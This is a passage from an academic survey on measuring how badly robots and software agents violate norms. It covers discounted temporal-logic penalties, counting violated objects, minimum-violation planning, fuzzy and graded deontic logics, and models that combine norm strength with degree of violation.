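Here $W_t$ is the norm's weight if the robot suspends it at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the penalty for later suspensions. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the cleaning norm has weight 1, suspending it for the first three steps gives a penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Suspending it forever from the first step gives 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the largest penalty possible for this norm. The penalties for different norms are added together, and the planner looks for a policy with the lowest expected total.

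### Four tests with the vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method in a simulation with two rooms, one robot and one human. They set the discount factor to 0.99, so suspending the cleaning norm for three steps carries a penalty of about 2.97 and suspending it forever carries a penalty of 100.

In the first scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm. It could not fully comply, because the human kept making messes and the battery kept running down. It vacuumed for as long as it could and then suspended the norm while it recharged, since a flat battery would have meant suspending the norm forever.

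The second scenario added the norm against damage and a puddle that would damage the robot if vacuumed. The puddle would evaporate in three steps. The penalty was 2.97 for waiting and 200 for damage, so the robot waited and cleaned any messes in the other room in the meantime.

The third scenario had broken glass on the floor, which would damage the robot if it vacuumed and injure the human if they walked in. Leaving the glass for even one step had an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up had a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuumed.

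In the last scenario, the robot could also warn the human about the glass, but the human was on the phone. The robot needed one step to reach them, and there was an 80% chance that they would still be talking, so the expected penalty for interrupting was 0.8 × 0.99 × 5 = 3.96. After a warning, the human could enter the room safely and the robot could leave the glass there, with a penalty of 100 for never having a clean room again. The total penalty of 103.96 was less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupted the call and left the glass on the floor forever.

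These choices look sensible, but the last one depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.999, leaving the glass would carry a discounted penalty of about 1,000, and the robot would vacuum it up. Discounting can also reverse the intended order of the norms. At 0.99, an injury that is certain to happen 528 steps from now has a discounted penalty of slightly less than 200, so the planner would select it over damaging the robot today.

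Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the total finite over an endless future, but they concede that it is debatable whether later violations should count as less wrong. Of the alternatives they consider, planning over a fixed number of steps is similarly short-sighted, and minimising the average amount of violation per step over an infinite future makes temporary violations irrelevant.

The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, there are 16 combinations of keeping and suspending them for every ordinary action, and with 20 norms there are more than a million.

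### Counting people and objects

With one-second time steps, a robot that talks over one person for five seconds suspends its norm as many times as a robot that cuts off five people for a second each. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, count people and objects instead. Their violation enumeration language extends LTL with variables that stand for objects, and a designer can mark a variable as "costly". The cost of violating a rule is then the number of objects for which the rule fails. Their rule against shoplifting is

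$$\langle o \rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{leave} \wedge \text{holding}(o) \wedge \neg\,\text{bought}(o))$$

The angle brackets mark $o$ as costly, so the cost is the number of unbought objects the robot carries out of the shop. If a rule has two costly variables, the cost is the number of pairs that violate it. For example, a rule against telling people secrets could count pairs of secret and listener, so telling two secrets to each of three people would have a cost of 6.

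Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, explicitly replace the earlier penalty per time step with a yes-or-no penalty. They treat a rule with a costly variable as a separate rule for each object, and each of these rules either holds or fails, however long the failure lasts. Talking over one person for five seconds would now carry a penalty of 1, and talking over five people would carry a penalty of 5.

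In the main example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. Besides the rule against shoplifting, it has a rule to leave the shop with as many of the items as possible. Its options compare as follows.

| Option | Items stolen | Items missing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one item, leave the other | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Buy one item, steal the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
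| Take nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Steal both items | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the planner added the two counts, buying one item and stealing the other would tie with buying one and leaving the other. The language prevents this by giving each rule a priority level as well as a weight. Within a level, the planner adds up weighted counts, so one rule can outweigh another. But no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh a violation at a higher one. The rule against shoplifting has the higher priority, so the robot buys one item and leaves the other.

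A large enough weight could have the same effect as a priority level, but only if the designer knows how many objects or people there will be. If an interruption has a weight of 10 and an undelivered message has a weight of 1, the robot will interrupt a speaker when that is the only way to deliver eleven messages. Kasenberg and colleagues give the designer's uncertainty about these numbers as one reason to use separate levels.

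The planner tracks which objects a rule fails for, so the robot can name them when asked what it did wrong. In the shopping example, it reports that it did not leave the store while holding the watch. Kasenberg and colleagues showed such dialogues to 89 people, who found them easier to understand than two simpler kinds of explanation. Participants rated how intelligible the robot was, how well they understood its decisions and how far they trusted it to obey norms. They did not rate how bad the violations were, so the study gives no evidence that people would count violations the way the planner does.

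### Skipped steps and unmet parts of a task

Researchers working on self-driving cars had penalized skipped steps several years before the vacuum robot work. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013) describes an algorithm that, when a goal can't be reached without breaking some rules, finds a route that breaks only the lowest-priority ones, for the shortest possible time.

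Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, define a "level of unsafety" for a trip. They treat the trip as a sequence of states and look for the cheapest set of states to delete so that the rest of the sequence obeys the rule. If a car must stay in the right lane but pulls out to pass an obstruction, deleting the states in which it was in the left lane leaves a compliant trip. Deleting a state costs the rule's weight multiplied by the time that the state lasted:

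$$\lambda = \min_I \sum_{i \in I} d_i\, w$$

Here $I$ is a set of states that can be deleted to leave a compliant sequence, $d_i$ is the duration of state $i$, and $w$ is the rule's weight. If the weight is 2 and the car spends two states of 3 seconds each in the left lane, the result is 12. Among the trips with the lowest level of unsafety, the planner picks the quickest.

Other planners count whole requirements. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) assigns a reward to each LTL formula and maximises the total for the formulas the robot satisfies. Partial compliance with a formula earns nothing. If one formula requires a delivery robot to visit wards A and B, reaching only ward A earns no reward, but if the designer had written a separate formula for each ward, the robot would earn the reward for ward A.

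Later methods assign penalties to the parts of a task that a robot fails to complete. Kalluraya, Zhou and Kantaros (2024), in *Minimum-Violation Temporal Logic Planning for Heterogeneous Robots under Robot Skill Failures*, consider a team in which a robot may lose a skill, such as the ability to grasp objects, while carrying out a task. The planner first tries to reassign the affected sub-task to another robot. If the team cannot do everything, the planner treats some sub-tasks as though they were done, choosing those with the lowest total penalty. If the team can complete only one of two sub-tasks, with penalties of 3 and 8, the planner drops the one with the penalty of 3. Hard safety rules carry an infinite penalty, so the planner never drops them.

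Deadlines need a different kind of penalty, because lateness is a matter of degree even when the task itself is not. *Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man game. Pac-Man must never hit an obstacle, should keep off the grass and should reach a pear within 10 seconds. If grass lies in the way, Pac-Man may have to either cross it or arrive late. The planner multiplies the violation penalty for each move by the time the move takes and adds up the results. It treats lateness as a continuous violation and entering the grass as a discrete one.

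Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, also let users assign penalties to substitutes. In their example, a robot must fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If the supermarket cannot supply them, buying the bread at a local bakery carries a penalty of 5, buying the ice cream at the nearest shop carries a penalty of 7, and leaving out the ice cream carries a penalty of 12. The planner multiplies the penalty by a weight and adds it to the length of the route. With a weight of 1, it would make a detour of up to 5 units of distance for the ice cream and skip it if the detour were any longer. The penalties grade partial compliance, but the user sets them. The planner uses a faster search that isn't guaranteed to find the plan with the lowest total, so it may return a slightly worse one.

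*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system by Neufeld in which an agent learns two estimates for each action, one of the expected reward and one of the expected number of violations. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations. An expected count weights the number of violations by their probability, so one certain violation and a 10% chance of ten violations both count as 1.

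### Choosing what counts as one violation

In the vacuum robot's model, a human is either injured or not, so a bruise and a broken leg each carry a penalty of 40,000 per step. The damage norm has the same limitation. Each step of vacuuming the puddle would take 2 of the robot's 10 units of health, but the penalty would be 200 per step even if it took 9. A single step that nearly destroyed the robot would add a penalty of 200, while two steps that took one unit each would add 398. A designer can split the injury norm in two, with a high weight for fractures and a low one for bruises, but the difference in severity then comes entirely from the weights.

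Counts also depend on how the designer divides time, even if the room, the norms and their weights stay the same. Ignoring discounting, waiting for the puddle to evaporate carries a penalty of 3. If the designer divides each time step into a hundred shorter ones, the penalty for the same wait rises to 300. If the damage still registers in only one step, its penalty remains 200, so the robot now vacuums up the puddle.

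Courts have faced the same problem. In *In re Snow* (1887), a Utah court had convicted Lorenzo Snow three times for living with several wives over 35 continuous months. A grand jury had divided the period among three indictments, and each conviction brought six months in prison and a $300 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court called the division "wholly arbitrary". It noted that monthly charges would have led to 17 and a half years in prison, and weekly charges to 74 years. The Court ruled that Snow had committed a single continuous offence.

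The Court relied on an English case from 1777 about a baker who had been fined four times for selling bread on one Sunday. Lord Mansfield had ruled that the law punished working on a Sunday, however long the work lasted, and that a tailor did not commit a new offence with every stitch. But one offence per Sunday is a crude measure of degree, because a baker who sells one loaf gets the same fine as one who bakes all day.

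Weighting by duration, as Reyes Castro and colleagues do, works better for violations that continue over time. Six seconds in the wrong lane count the same whether the planner divides them into two states or sixty. But duration is a poor measure of events such as thefts and insults, since a quick theft is no less serious than a slow one.

For these events, counting people or objects usually makes more sense, but the designer must decide what counts as one object. A robot that steals a carton of a dozen eggs could be counted as stealing one carton or twelve eggs. If it talks over a speaker in front of thirty people, the cost in the violation enumeration language is 1 when the costly variable stands for speakers and 30 when it stands for listeners. The better choice depends on whether the norm is meant to protect the person talking or the people trying to hear.

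## Fuzzy and graded deontic logics

Norms often depend on words such as "dressed", "distressed" and "polite", which are hard to quantify. A care robot may have a rule against opening the curtains while a resident is undressed, but a resident in a nightgown is neither clearly dressed nor clearly undressed. Fuzzy logic, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work on fuzzy sets in the 1960s, handles such words by giving each statement a degree of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). A membership function assigns the degree, for example 0.8 to "the resident is dressed" when she is wearing a nightgown.

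A logic of norms can assign degrees to different things. It can grade what the norm requires, so that the resident is dressed to degree 0.8. It can grade the obligation, so that the robot ought, to some degree, to keep the curtains shut. Or it can treat both as simply true or false and attach a number to the whole norm, such as its priority or probability. A norm's priority, however, does not distinguish a slight violation from a serious one.

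### Gödel and Łukasiewicz operations

Two-valued logic has one truth table for "and" and one for "if". When statements can be partly true, many formulas match those tables at 0 and 1 but differ in between. *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (Dellunde and Godo, 2008) uses the two best-known sets of formulas, both older than fuzzy logic.

| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | $\min(x, y)$ | $\max(x + y - 1,\ 0)$ |
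| if $x$ then $y$, when $x \leq y$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| if $x$ then $y$, when $x > y$ | $y$ | $1 - x + y$ |
| not $x$ | $1$ if $x = 0$, otherwise $0$ | $1 - x$ |

Both logics define "if" in terms of "and", so that the value of "if $x$ then $y$" is the largest $z$ for which the value of "$x$ and $z$" is at most $y$. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "if 0.8 then 0.6" has the value 0.8, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Under this definition, an implication is completely true exactly when its second part is at least as true as its first.

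Gödel logic and Łukasiewicz logic differ mainly in how they use truth values. *Tableaux for epistemic Gödel logic* (2025) points out that the truth of a formula in Gödel logic depends only on the order of the values. Łukasiewicz logic also uses the distances between them.

### Norms with graded content

Suppose a norm requires a resident to be dressed to degree 0.8 before a robot opens the curtains, and the robot opens them when she is dressed to degree 0.6. If the robot's compliance is the truth value of the implication "if 0.8 then 0.6", it is 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.6 in Gödel logic.

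The Łukasiewicz value is 1 minus the shortfall of 0.2, and the shortfall is a violation metric of the kind that Censi and colleagues use for cars. The Gödel value is just the level that the robot reached, however much more the norm required. If the norm had required only 0.61, the Gödel value would still be 0.6, while the Łukasiewicz value would rise to 0.99. The Gödel value also jumps at the threshold, from 0.79 to 1 as the resident goes from 0.79 to 0.8.

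Suppose that the robot has two norms and meets each to degree 0.7. Joined by "and", they score 0.4 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.7 in Gödel logic. Gödel's "and" keeps only the worst result, like robustness in signal temporal logic. Łukasiewicz's "and" adds the two shortfalls of 0.3. Joining a fully satisfied norm to the others leaves this score unchanged, whereas it would raise an average. But the score cannot fall below 0, so four norms each met to degree 0.7 score 0, the same as four norms that the robot ignored completely. Listing one norm twice also lowers the score.

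The implication form suits comparative norms, which demand more as a condition holds to a greater degree. *Fuzzy Deontics* (Sadegh-Zadeh, 2012) proposes numerical fuzzy rules for stating them. One such norm is that the richer people are, the more they should give to charity. Someone who is rich to degree 0.3 and generous to degree 0.5 complies fully, but someone equally generous who is rich to degree 0.9 has a Łukasiewicz compliance of 0.6.

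When only the condition of a norm is partly true, the choice of logic matters even more. If a resident is distressed to degree 0.4 and the robot does nothing to help, its compliance with "if she is distressed, help her" is 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0 in Gödel logic, where doing nothing is a total violation at any degree of distress above 0.

Assadi and Inverardi work through the curtain rule in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026). When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it does so if she is dressed, but refuses if she is undressed unless she is highly distressed. The resident rates tops at 0.4, skirts and trousers at 0.5, nightgowns at 0.8, dresses at 1 and items such as socks at 0.1. The robot adds the ratings of the clothes she is wearing and compares the total with her threshold of 0.8, so a shirt and a skirt (0.9) count as dressed.

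For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high (or, for age, young, middle-aged or old). A table of rules assigns a distress level $D_i$ to every combination: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Each rule has a weight $w_i$ equal to the lowest of its four membership degrees, and the final score is the weighted average:

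$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i D_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the rules for medium distress have a total weight of 0.4 and those for high distress have 0.6, the score is 0.68. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the score is 0.635, which is above their cut-off of 0.6 for high distress, so the robot opens the curtains.

The robot thus uses degrees only to reach two yes-or-no verdicts, on whether she is dressed and whether she is highly distressed. If it mistakenly opened the curtains on one resident wearing only a shirt and another wearing only socks, both would count as undressed. The first resident's rating was 0.4 below her threshold and the second's was 0.7 below, but the method discards that difference. Assadi and Inverardi present only this one worked case as evidence, with no trial in a care home, and they note that nobody has yet fully built and validated a fuzzy system for ethical decisions. *Survey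 of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) describes a scheme that keeps degrees for longer. It gives each possible act a degree of compliance on dimensions such as privacy and fairness, then combines these into a score for choosing between acts.

Legal categories are often vague too. *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation* (da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues, 2017) grades membership of a category by similarity to a prototype, a typical example of the category. If a case shares $c$ features with the prototype and differs in $d$, its similarity is $c/(c+d)$. A norm then applies only to the degree that its conditions are true.

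Da Costa Pereira and colleagues use the example of an Italian law of 2004 that allowed medically assisted reproduction only for sterile or infertile couples. Some couples could conceive but carried a serious genetic disease, and wanted the treatment because it could detect the disease early. The paper supposes that such a couple shares four features with a typical fertile couple and differs in six, which makes them able to have children to degree 0.4. The argument that they are fertile, and so may not have the treatment, starts with a strength of 0.4 and drops to 0.2 because of a counterargument that their children would probably not live long. These degrees measure how well the law's categories fit the couple, not how seriously a clinic would break the law by treating them.

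### Obligations that hold to a degree

Fermüller (2025) remarks in *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning* that "you should not kill innocent children", "you should not lie" and "you should be polite" hardly seem equally true. He describes two ways to derive an obligation from the goodness of an outcome. Suppose that keeping a metre away from people has a goodness of 0.7. A designer can set a threshold, say 0.6, which makes "the robot should keep a metre away" simply true. Or the designer can use the goodness as the truth degree, which makes the obligation graded, true to degree 0.7.

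Fermüller also wants to grade situations by how well they can still satisfy a set of norms. In a well-known puzzle by James Forrester, murder is forbidden, but anyone who murders must do so gently. Once a murder is certain, a gentle one is the best remaining outcome. This extends the ranking of fallback options in the cottage-fence example.

Ausín and Peña (2012), in *Soft Deontic Logic*, go further and let obligation and permission themselves come in degrees. They reject the assumption that every statement is wholly true or false. Their principle of proportionality rules out "deontic leaps", in which a tiny change in the facts turns a fully permitted act into a fully forbidden one. They base it on a principle of justice, which they trace to Leibniz, that similar cases should receive similar treatment. Whatever one thinks about abortion, a law that permits it on the 90th day after conception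 and treats it as murder on the 91st violates this principle.

In Ausín and Peña's logic, an act is permitted to the extent that there is no obligation to refrain from it. For example, if the obligation to refrain holds to degree 0.3, the act is forbidden to degree 0.3 and permitted to degree 0.7. Being both forbidden and permitted would be a contradiction in classical logic, where a contradiction entails every statement. They therefore use a paraconsistent logic, which can contain some contradictions without this result. It has a mild "not", which allows for degrees, and a strong "not at all", which follows the classical rules. Conflicting rights, such as a homeless person's right to a dwelling and an occupant's right to stay in one, can then both hold in part.

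They also connect duties to facts. If A is true, a duty to do B-if-A implies a duty to do B, so a delivery robot that must give a warning if it comes too close to someone acquires a duty to give one when it does. But they reject the rule of standard deontic logic that whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory. Nobody can square the circle, so avoiding murder trivially entails not squaring it. It would be odd to conclude from a ban on murder that the law also forbids squaring the circle.

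This logic can express a slight violation directly. For example, it can forbid passing someone at 0.9 m to a small degree and passing at 0.2 m to a large one. It doesn't determine the degrees, however. Proportionality requires similar distances to have similar degrees, but the degree could rise gently or fairly steeply as the distance shrinks, so a designer still has to choose a violation metric.

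Nickles (2007), in *Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence*, bases degrees of normativity on social expectations. According to Dellunde and Godo's summary, an expectation is normative to the degree that it resists social change over time. For example, passengers whose bus is late every day soon expect it to be late, but people in a queue go on expecting others to wait their turn even after several have pushed in. Nickles measures how well an agent adheres to norms by the "norm deviance" of its conduct, so the strength of a norm is measured separately from its violation. A robot that used this approach would need a history of people's expectations as well as a record of its own behaviour.

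Few other logics of this kind exist. Some logics grade obligations without using truth degrees, such as that of Gustafsson, de Lima and Peterson, who reject fuzzy logic. Fermüller (2024), in *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics*, calls the literature on graded deontic logic "still very sparse". The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) is supporting his group with about €490,000 from 2025 to 2027. The group plans a general framework for building and comparing such logics, because many combinations of scales, operations and orderings are possible and nobody has shown that one is best.

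### Priorities and probabilities of norms

Dellunde and Godo leave obligations as they are in standard deontic logic and add degrees in a second layer. Their logic is meant for software agents that face norms of unequal importance, sometimes from institutions with contradictory rules. Designers can't simply remove all conflicts beforehand, because checking for them is computationally intractable.

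In the lower layer, a norm $\varphi$, such as $O(k)$ for "the robot ought to keep its distance", is either true or false in each possible world. The upper layer has two operators. $N\varphi$ is the norm's degree of necessity, which Dellunde and Godo mainly treat as its priority, and $P\varphi$ is its probability. Each operator measures the set of worlds in which the norm is true:

$$\|N\varphi\| = \mu(\{w : \varphi \text{ is true at } w\})$$

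The formula for $P$ is the same, but $\mu$ is an ordinary probability. If the obligation to keep a distance holds in two worlds with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and fails in a third with probability 0.2, then $PO(k)$ is 0.8. For $N$, the measure of the intersection of two sets of worlds is the smaller of their two measures, so a pair of norms has the priority of the less important one. $N$ uses Gödel operations because only the order of priorities matters, while $P$ uses Łukasiewicz operations because calculating with probabilities requires addition.

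The most useful formulas have the form $r \rightarrow N\varphi$, where $r$ is a fixed number. An implication is completely true exactly when its second part is at least as true as its first, so this formula means that $\varphi$ has a priority of at least $r$. Likewise, $r \rightarrow P\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ has a probability of at least $r$.

Dellunde and Godo's main example is a company that owes premium customers a discount but must not give a discount on special orders. John is a premium customer who has placed a special order. In standard deontic logic, the two rules lead to a contradiction. Suppose the discount rule has a priority of 0.5 and the special-order rule has a priority of 0.8. The contradiction depends on both rules, so it follows only to degree 0.5. The agent then accepts only conclusions that follow to a degree above 0.5, so it concludes that John must not get the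 discount.

This method can discard too much. If the company also has a rule with a priority of 0.4 that every customer must get a receipt, John loses his right to a receipt, although receipts have nothing to do with the conflict. Chellas's minimal deontic logic, which *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) sets out, avoids the contradiction without degrees. It is a weaker two-valued system that tolerates conflicting obligations, but it doesn't settle whether John gets his discount, whereas the priorities do.

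Dellunde and Godo illustrate $P$ with a disabled shopper who wants to know which of two supermarkets is more likely to have an accessible entrance and reserved parking spaces free of other people's cars. They compare the two values of $PO(\text{accessible} \wedge \text{spaces free})$ and describe them as probabilities of compliance. By their own definition, though, $PO(\ldots)$ is the probability that access and free spaces are obligatory. That probability could be 1 for a supermarket that ignores the obligation every day. The shopper needs the probability of $\text{accessible} \wedge \text{spaces free}$ without the $O$, but the formal language excludes this because it allows $P$ only in front of formulas whose basic statements all lie within the scope of an $O$.

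The technical results are stronger than the examples. Both logics leave standard deontic logic intact because they prove no new theorems about ordinary obligations. A logic is sound if its rules prove only formulas that are true in every model, and complete if they prove all such formulas. Dellunde and Godo prove that the logic of $N$ is both, whatever set of $N$-formulas one starts from. Their proof replaces each $N\varphi$ with a simple variable, which reduces the problem to a version of Gödel logic that Petr Hájek had already shown to be complete. If that logic can't prove a formula, some assignment of degrees makes the formula less than completely true. Dellunde and Godo turn this assignment into a measure on possible worlds that makes the original formula less than completely true as well.

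Dellunde and Godo prove that the logic of $P$ has a weaker property called Pavelka completeness, which means that a formula's truth degree, given some assumptions, equals its provability degree. The truth degree is the greatest lower bound of the formula's values in the models where the assumptions are completely true. The provability degree is the least upper bound of the numbers $r$ for which one can prove from the assumptions that the formula is true to at least degree $r$. A formula may still be unprovable when it is completely true in every model where the assumptions are, because one may be able to prove only that its degree is at least 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

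Neither logic can by itself express a slight violation, and Dellunde and Godo say they did not intend to make obligation itself fuzzy. If the delivery robot's one-metre norm has a priority of 0.7, the priority is the same whether the robot passes someone at 0.9 m or 0.2 m, and "the robot keeps its distance" is simply false in both cases. A designer could rank the two passes by adding a half-metre norm with a higher priority, but a pass at 0.9 m would still rank equally with one at 0.6 m.

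Fermüller adapts Dellunde and Godo's logic to the problem of combining many people's opinions into a consistent whole. Majority voting can fail at this even when every voter is consistent. If one of three people accepts both A and B, another accepts only A and the third accepts only B, then a majority accepts A and a majority accepts B, but a majority rejects "A and B". Most results for graded opinions are also negative. Fermüller finds more ways to reach a consistent result when people grade statements about what should be the case. Such a method could help set a norm's strength from a survey, but it would not measure how far a particular act departs from the norm.

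### Where the numbers come from

A fuzzy system needs a membership function for every vague word, and researchers have obtained them in very different ways. In the curtain example, the resident rates her own clothes. The function for "young", by contrast, comes from papers that Zadeh wrote in the 1970s about the meaning of words. It is 1 up to the age of 25, and from then on it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{x - 25}{5}\right)^2}$$

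so someone is young to degree 0.5 at 30 and 0.2 at 35. Nothing about distress in care homes supports these particular values. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes a system that could learn its fuzzy rules from data, but in the current version human experts write them by hand.

Similarity to a prototype depends on what counts as one feature, so it is less objective than it looks. If a lawyer lists two more differences between the Italian couple and a typical fertile couple, the similarity falls from 4/10 to 4/12. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues allow the features to be weighted, but someone must then choose the weights.

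Philosophers have raised a more general objection to exact degrees. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017), a survey of theories of vagueness, describes the worry that it seems wrong to tie a word like "red" to one exact function, since our use of the word doesn't single one out. The same worry applies to "distressed". Whether the robot opens the curtains depends on whether a resident is distressed to degree 0.59 or 0.61, and it's hard to see what would make one figure right and the other wrong.

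One reply is to rely only on the order of the degrees. People often agree that one resident is more distressed than another even if they can't put numbers on it, and Gödel logic needs only that ordering. But the curtain robot adds up clothing ratings and averages distress levels, and both calculations depend on the sizes of the numbers. Gödel logic also can't treat a shortfall of 0.2 as twice a shortfall of 0.1.

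A better defence applies to personal norms. If the rule exists to protect a resident's own sense of privacy, her ratings are the right ones to use, even if other people would rate the same clothes differently. That defence doesn't extend to distress, where a wrong function could harm her. It also doesn't justify every calculation with her ratings. Assadi and Inverardi's algorithm counts repeated values only once, so that extra pairs of socks don't add up to an outfit. If a resident rated shirts and skirts at 0.5 each, wearing both would total only 0.5, and the robot would treat her as undressed.

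### Vagueness and partial violation

Even a perfect membership function for "dressed" would not necessarily measure how badly someone had broken a norm about dressing. A vague norm has borderline cases, in which it is unclear whether a violation occurred at all, but a partial or slight violation can be clear. A car going 46 km/h has definitely exceeded a 45 km/h limit, and "the car exceeded the limit" is exactly as true at 46 km/h as at 90 km/h.

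A clear violation can also be less serious than a borderline one. Taking a grape from a shop without paying is clearly theft, but very minor. Switching off a patient's life support may be a borderline case of killing, but if it is killing, it could be extremely serious. If "this is theft" is true to degree 1 and "this is killing" is true to degree 0.5, a program that treated truth degrees as severity would rate taking the grape as twice as bad as switching off the life support.

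Truth degrees also have a maximum. Suppose a norm forbids the delivery robot to stand "near" people, and any distance under half a metre counts as near to degree 1. Standing 0.4 m away then gets the same score as pressing against someone's legs. The degree varies only across the borderline range, but many of the differences that matter for severity fall outside it.

The best reply is that a designer can define a function for the degree to which the robot satisfies the norm, instead of grading the ordinary word. If the function falls linearly from 1 at one metre to 0 at contact, the two passes at 0.9 m and 0.2 m have compliance degrees of 0.9 and 0.2, and no vagueness is involved. This works, but the function is just a rescaled distance metric, which engineers already use without fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic adds a precise choice of how to combine scores, such as adding the shortfalls or keeping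 only the largest.

Vagueness still matters in deciding whether a norm applies. If it is unclear whether a corridor counts as part of the isolation ward, the ward's stricter distance rule may apply there to degree 0.5. The evaluator should record that degree alongside the distance, because otherwise a small breach of a rule that clearly applied could get the same score as a large breach of a rule that barely applied.

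### Legal cut-offs

Courts and robots often have to turn a degree into a decision. A couple is either allowed the treatment or not, and in Italy the Constitutional Court settled the matter in 2015 by declaring the restriction unconstitutional. Assadi and Inverardi use cut-offs to decide about the curtains, but these create the leaps that Ausín and Peña object to. For example, a resident with a distress score of 0.59 gets the opposite response to one with 0.61.

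Someone could use a sorites argument to reduce the distance required by a graded rule to zero: if 1 m is acceptable, so is 99 cm, and if 99 cm is, so is 98 cm, and so on. A fuzzy logician can reply that each step is true only to degree 0.99. In Łukasiewicz logic, each step then lowers the conclusion's guaranteed degree of truth by 0.01, so it falls to 0.5 after 50 steps. This explains how seemingly harmless concessions lead to an unacceptable result, but it doesn't determine the shortest acceptable distance.

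A decision can have a cut-off while the response still varies by degree, as with fines that rise with a driver's speed. The curtain robot either opens the curtains or leaves them closed, but a robot could open them partway, letting in some light while keeping an undressed resident out of view.

How easily people can predict the effect of a cut-off also depends on what it applies to. A cut-off of 0.6 on a weighted average of rules about age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature is as sharp as a cut-off of one metre, but neither the resident nor her nurse could easily predict whether she will score above or below it.

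## How the severity of a violation relates to the strength of the norm

The severity of a close pass by the delivery robot depends partly on the strength of the one-metre rule and partly on the size of the shortfall. It isn't obvious how to combine these factors, even for passes with the same consequences, and under one definition of strength there is nothing to combine.

### Multiplying strength by degree

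The simplest proposal is a product:

$$\text{severity} = \text{strength} \times \text{degree of violation}$$

A robot planner that multiplies a violation metric by a weight follows this model if the weight represents norm strength. Suppose the one-metre rule has a strength of 2 in the lobby and 20 in the isolation ward. A pass at 0.2 m in the lobby is a gross breach of a weak norm, with a severity of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A pass at 0.9 m in the ward is a slight breach of a strong norm, with a severity of 20 × 0.1 = 2. The ward pass is slightly worse, but if the ward's rule had a strength of 15, its severity would be 1.5 and the lobby pass would be slightly worse.

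People could easily disagree about a case this close, so this sensitivity is a minor objection. A bigger problem is that the results for weak norms depend on whether the degree of violation has a maximum. The robot can't come closer than 0 m, so no pass in the lobby can have a severity above 2. Other violations have no such limit. In Malle's example, talking on the phone in a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing another passenger to the ground. If the degree of the phone violation is the length of the call, a long enough call is rated as more severe than the push, which few people would accept. A designer can avoid this by capping the degree at 1, so that a violation's severity never exceeds the strength of the norm.

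Multiplication also requires more than a ranking. A strength of 20 has to be ten times a strength of 2, just as 20 kg is ten times 2 kg. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, thinks intuition gives at least rough measures of this kind. He finds it clear, for instance, that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise.

Malle measured norm strength in four studies by asking people to rank or rate words such as "discouraged" and "forbidden" by how strongly they prohibit or prescribe an action. Rankings and ratings gave nearly the same order. In the last study, 190 people ranked and then rated either prescriptions or prohibitions, and Malle kept the words that were clearly distinct on both measures. These words form five grades of prescription and five of prohibition, with mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 11.

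| Grade | Prescription | Rating | Prohibition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |
| Second | encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| Third | called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
| Fourth | expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| Strongest | required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |

Malle leaves open whether equal steps in the ratings reflect equal steps in strength. Even if they do, multiplying a rating by the size of a violation also requires a scale with a true zero, and this scale starts at 1, which stands for "a little bit". Suppose one person breaks a "frowned upon" norm by 2.7 units and another breaks a "forbidden" norm by 1 unit. The products are about 11.5 and 10.6, so the first violation counts as worse. If the scale had run from 0 to 10 and everyone had answered one point lower, the products would be about 8.8 and 9.6, and the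 second violation would count as worse.

Malle expects his scale to predict moral judgments, because someone who knows how strong a norm is also knows how bad it is to violate it. But strength alone can't determine how bad a violation is when people can break the norm by different amounts, since the norm is equally strong for a slight breach and a gross one. Malle also cautions that people who judge a violation consider its outcome and the violator's mental state and character, which makes the effect of norm strength hard to isolate. He avoided this problem by asking about words instead of violations, so his studies don't test the product model.

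### Deriving strength from the mildest violation

*Deontic logic for obligations that vary in degrees* (Gustafsson, de Lima and Peterson, 2009) derives the strength of an obligation from how good or bad the possible outcomes are, rather than the reverse. Roughly, the strength of an obligation is set by how bad its mildest violation is.

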